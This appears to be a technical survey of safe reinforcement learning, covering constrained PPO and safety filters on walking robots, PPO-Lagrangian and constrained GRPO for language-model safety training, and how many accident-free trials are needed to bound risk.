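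One reason plain PPO rarely appears in hardware tests is that it might damage the robot. *LoComposition* (2026) found that a walking policy trained without operating limits exploited errors in the simulator and broke the limits that the real machine needs. Adding constraints cut these violations by more than 99%, and only the constrained policy was then run on a real Go2 robot.

| Study | Hardware test | Plain PPO on hardware? | Limits tested |
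|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 25 minutes outdoors | No | Joint angle, velocity and torque |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | 160 attempts per version | No | Joint torque |
| As and colleagues, Go1 | 10 trials per policy | No | Joint angle |
| Ding and colleagues | 20 gear assemblies | Yes | Contact force |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 runs of 10 seconds | Yes | Energy use |

Joint and force limits matter for safety because a robot that overloads a motor may fall on someone, but a robot can obey all of them and still walk into a person. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) includes people in the constrained problem, using PPO-Lagrangian to train a robot to follow someone through a crowd. The robot relies on a separate program to predict where nearby people will walk, so errors in those predictions can undermine its constraints.

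### Shields on physical robots

Roboticists usually call a shield a safety filter. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares three on a real Go2: one that plans ahead, one that corrects commands in real time, and a combination of the two. The planning filter failed all ten trials in a test with a moving obstacle. The real-time filter was more reliable but interfered with the task more. The combination had the highest success rate in every experiment, including one where a yoga ball rolled towards a humanoid at 1.1 metres per second.

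The researchers also filmed robots avoiding a pedestrian and a pursuing dog. These demonstrations are more relevant to harm to people than the joint-limit tests are. But the experiments compare filters with one another, so they don't show how much safer a shield is than PPO or a constrained policy.

To compare filters fairly, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested each one on a real humanoid with the same ten randomly generated arrangements of start, goal and obstacle (a blue bin). The researchers placed the bin close to the robot's path so that the controller would be expected to hit it without a filter.

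*FAITH* (2026) trains PPO with a learned filter already in place, so the reward covers only the task. If the filter finds no safe action, it looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, much like the fallback in a gridworld shield. A real humanoid robot recovered from a light push while avoiding boxes. The paper describes these demonstrations as qualitative, reports no accident rates, and states that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee.

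Physical robots have a timing problem that gridworlds don't, because a gridworld doesn't advance until the shield has finished calculating. The humanoid's laser scanner updates ten times a second, while the controller acts 50 times a second and reuses the last scan in between. An object moving at 1.1 metres per second travels 11 centimetres between scans. *Shield-Loco* (2026), which puts a filter over a fixed walking policy on a Go2, lets the robot keep walking while the filter calculates. Slow calculation doesn't make the robot lose its balance, but the filter's plan may be out of date by the time the robot follows it.

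### PPO-Lagrangian for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model on which responses people find more helpful and a separate cost model on which they find more harmful. PPO-Lagrangian then maximises the average reward R while keeping the average cost C under a limit.

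Each word or part of a word is an action, and R and C are scored only at the end of the response. As in robot tasks, the training signal is (R − λC)/(1 + λ). For example, a model might give a detailed but harmful answer with R = 2 and C = 1.5, or a cautious one with R = 1 and C = −1. PPO favours the harmful answer when λ is below 0.4 and the cautious one when it is above 0.4.

Training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dai and colleagues give half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost. If k is the half added to the reward and subtracted from the cost, the signal becomes

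((R + k) − λ(C − k))/(1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) + k.

The multiplier cancels out of the last term, so the pull towards the original model stays equally strong however much λ changes.

A response counts as safe if the cost model scores it at zero or less (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, 2024). But an average cost of zero doesn't mean that every response is safe, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. With the two answers above, the model could give the harmful one 40% of the time and still have an average cost of zero. In Safety Gym, safe steps can't offset unsafe ones because the cost is never negative.

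*BeaverTails* (2023) reports early results for this kind of training on Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, cost scores fell while reward scores rose, so the model didn't become safer just by refusing to help. However, learned models produced both these scores and the scores used in training. The results show that the optimisation worked, but are weaker evidence that people would have found the responses less harmful.

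Later work kept the basic design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that read images and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF on several benchmarks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the seven-billion-parameter cost model from 2023, but the language model it trains has only 70 million parameters, so success there is weak evidence about much larger models.

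### When GRPO replaces PPO

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but doesn't need a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this standardisation can interfere with a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the model writes four equally helpful responses, two of them harmful with a cost of 1. If the program multiplies the cost by λ and subtracts it from the reward before standardising, the harmful responses score λ less than the others. Standardising then gives the harmless responses +1 and the harmful ones −1, whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so raising λ doesn't change the update. Standardising reward and cost separately, and only then multiplying the cost by λ, fixes this. The harmless responses get +λ and the harmful ones −λ. The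 method also uses costs of 0 or 1, so the limit is the permitted rate of harmful responses.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same correction to robot models that take in images and written instructions and produce movements. It trains them inside a learned simulation of the world, which may also introduce error into the cost.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) finds that a biased cost model can make the constraint ineffective, just as a sensor that misses half of a robot's falls can. The researchers correct the cost model by labelling a few hundred training responses and fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed rates of harm. They also keep the multiplier from cancelling out.

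On prompts held out from training, these changes reduced harmful responses from 8.9% with standard GRPO to 4.8%, with a reduction in every training run. The biggest improvements were on attacks hidden in images and on a benchmark that the method hadn't used before. The language model Qwen3.8-Max labelled the responses for both the correction and the final evaluation, so any harm it consistently fails to detect would be missing from both.

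### Why a gridworld shield doesn't transfer to text

The exact shields for gridworlds need a list of unsafe states. An 8 × 8 grid has only 64 cells to check, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word parts) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The transitions within a response are easy to predict, since each action adds a token to the text. But no one can list the harmful texts, and whether a text does harm can depend on who reads it and what they do next.

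*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method closer to a shield. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model and a cost model to choose between candidate responses. The multiplier comes from a calculation with a single unknown. Choosing between complete responses solves the constrained problem, but the constraint applies to expected cost, not to the cost of each response. When the method steers the text piece by piece, it is only a heuristic. Choosing between complete responses worked best and came close to methods that retrain the model.

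### How many trials without an accident

The 299 clean tries a learned shield needs before it can accept a 1% risk are an example of the statistical rule of three. After n trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is about 1% for 300 trials.

| Trials without an accident | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
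| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A safety filter could therefore complete ten trials without an accident and still have an accident rate of one in four. The rule also works for continuous time. If Raibo had no falls in its 25 minutes of recorded walking, it could still fall once every eight minutes on average.

Comparing two methods takes even more trials. Suppose plain PPO has an accident in 1% of trials and a safe method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 trials of each method. None of the hardware experiments above ran nearly that many. They can detect large changes in quantities measured in every trial, such as energy use or peak force, but not a change in the rate of rare accidents.

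Showing that a robot has an accident in fewer than one trial in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without an accident. At ten seconds each, that is 83 hours of operation, not counting time for resets. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The trials must also represent the conditions of use, so repeating one short walk in a laboratory 30,000 times would reveal little about how safely the robot moves on stairs or in crowds.

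Language models can easily produce 30,000 responses, but a person or an automatic judge has to check them. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, people have to review roughly 300 false alarms. If it overlooks a whole category of harm, generating more responses won't reveal it. The rule of three also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but an attacker keeps rewriting a prompt until one version works.
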